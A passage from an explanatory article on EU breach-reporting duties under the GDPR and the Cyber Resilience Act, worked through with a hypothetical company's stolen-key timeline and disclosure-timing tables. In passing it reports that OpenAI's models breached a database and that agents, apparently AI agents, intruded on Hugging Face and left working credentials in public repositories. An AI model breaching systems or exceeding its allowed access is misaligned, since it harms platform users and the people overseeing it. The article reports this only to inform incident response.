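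Stealing a cloud key leads to a personal-data breach if the thief uses the key to read, delete or change personal data, but the theft alone is not necessarily a breach. A thief who relabels emails in Larkfield's training data could therefore cause a breach without copying anything. A stolen user token may also reveal personal data directly, since Lasso's researchers could use one to look up its owner's name and email address.

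According to the European Data Protection Board, a company becomes aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. It can investigate briefly before reaching that point. An unread alert like Hugging Face's in July would probably not start the 72-hour reporting period, but the regulator might ask why nobody had read it.

The GDPR applies to hosted platforms that handle the data of people in the EU, but their duties depend on their role. Hugging Face decides how to use its users' account details, so it has to notify the data protection authority itself if someone steals them. If Larkfield stores customers' emails in a private dataset and someone steals them, Larkfield probably has to notify the authority instead. Hugging Face then has to tell Larkfield without undue delay, and Larkfield's 72-hour deadline for notifying the authority normally starts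 when it learns of the breach.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that companies supply commercially in the EU. Its reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, 15 months before most of its other rules, and also apply to products already on sale. They did not apply to the July intrusion, which happened two months before they started.

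A manufacturer must report any flaw in its product that attackers are exploiting and any severe incident that affects the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of the problem. The final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification, and the final report on a flaw is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the act sets no number of hours for this.

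An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into the product or weaken the product's ability to protect important data or functions, even before anyone has found damage. A thief with the token that publishes a product's updates could use it to add malicious code, so the manufacturer may have to report the theft even if every update looks clean.

The act generally does not cover a hosted platform merely because other people publish software there. Its preamble says that hosting software in an open repository does not in itself count as supplying it on the market. The act can cover an online service if a product needs it to work and the product's manufacturer is responsible for developing it. For example, if Larkfield sold an email program that sent messages to Larkfield's own server for rating, the act would cover that server, but it would not cover Hugging Face just because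 the program downloaded its model from there.

The act does not cover free software that nobody supplies commercially. It defines software as computer code, so its treatment of a file that contains only weights is less clear. Another EU law, NIS2, covers cloud services and has similar reporting deadlines for significant incidents. Whether it applies to a platform depends on the platform's size and services.

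### A list that grows for ten days

Suppose Larkfield does sell an email program in the EU, with its urgency model included. Sixty customers have also given Larkfield keys to their mailboxes, and only the customers can revoke those keys. On Monday, 5 October 2026, Larkfield discovers that a thief has broken into its build server and put a malicious pickle file into the program's latest update. The server could read all 60 keys.

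| Date | Discovery or deadline | Stolen mailbox keys found so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October, 10:00 | Larkfield discovers the malicious update | 0 |
| 6 October, 10:00 | Early warning due under the Cyber Resilience Act | 0 |
| 7 October, 15:00 | Investigators find three customers' names and keys in the thief's files | 3 |
| 8 October, 10:00 | Fuller notification due under the Cyber Resilience Act | 3 |
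| 10 October, 15:00 | Notice due under the GDPR | 3 |
| 12 October | Decoding more of the files reveals 11 keys | 14 |
| 15 October | A copy of the thief's files on another server reveals five more | 19 |
| 8 November | Final report due under the Cyber Resilience Act, if the notification went out on 8 October | 19 |

The GDPR deadline is based on the assumption that Larkfield first became aware of a personal-data breach on 7 October. If Larkfield had evidence on 5 October that the thief had read the keys, the notice would be due on 8 October.

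In either case, Larkfield will have found only three of the 19 stolen keys when the notice is due. It should still send the notice on time, because the GDPR allows a company to provide information in phases. Larkfield should write that it has identified three customers so far, not that the thief stole three keys. As it finds the other 16, it can add them to the same notice and warn their owners.

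The malicious pickle file makes the Cyber Resilience Act fairly easy to apply. If the thief had only changed numbers in a safetensors file, Larkfield would have to decide whether rating emails was an important function of its product. The act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but the later deadlines still matter.

### How early to tell users

Larkfield also has to decide when to warn customers. The next table adds up the days that each of the 19 stolen keys keeps working after 5 October if customers replace their keys on the day they are warned.

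| Who gets a warning, and when | Total days that stolen keys keep working | Customers who replace a key that nobody stole |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 customers, on 5 October | 0 | 41 |
| Each affected customer, when Larkfield finds the key | 133 | 0 |
| All 19 affected customers, on 15 October | 190 | 0 |

Warning all 60 customers immediately is best if replacing a key takes five minutes. If replacing a key stops a customer's business for a day, Larkfield might reasonably start with customers whose mailboxes hold the most sensitive data. Waiting for a complete list is the worst choice for security, because the thief can use the three keys already identified while investigators look for the other 16.

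One of the two main arguments against early disclosure is that the first account may be wrong. LiteLLM's first explanation of the attack against it and OpenAI's first description of the database its models had breached both needed correcting. But these mistakes probably did little harm to users, who needed to replace exposed credentials whatever the cause. Ultralytics made a more dangerous mistake when it released version 8.3.42 as a fix, because that version still contained the malicious code and users who trusted it installed the code again. A company can warn people early and still wait for better evidence before it calls anything safe.

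The other objection is that a notice may help an intruder who still has access. A thief who reads that Larkfield has found the malicious update may immediately use the remaining keys, delete evidence or move to another machine. For this reason, OWASP recommends limiting the public release of technical details during containment. The Trivy intruder returned after Aqua disclosed the first theft, but Aqua attributes this to its incomplete rotation of credentials, not to the disclosure.

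This objection is stronger against a detailed public notice than against a report to the authorities, which is not public. It can justify a short delay if Larkfield is about to disconnect the build server, but not a ten-day wait. Hugging Face published its July notice three days after cutting off the agents. By then, the agents had already left working credentials in public repositories. An earlier warning would have helped users with secrets on the platform, even without details of how the agents got in.

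Some technical details help other defenders more than they help the intruder, who already knows which accounts and servers the attack used. The name of OpenAI's registry was one such detail in July. Larkfield could send such details privately to Hugging Face and its other suppliers on 5 October, while telling customers only which keys to replace, which update to remove and when to expect more news.
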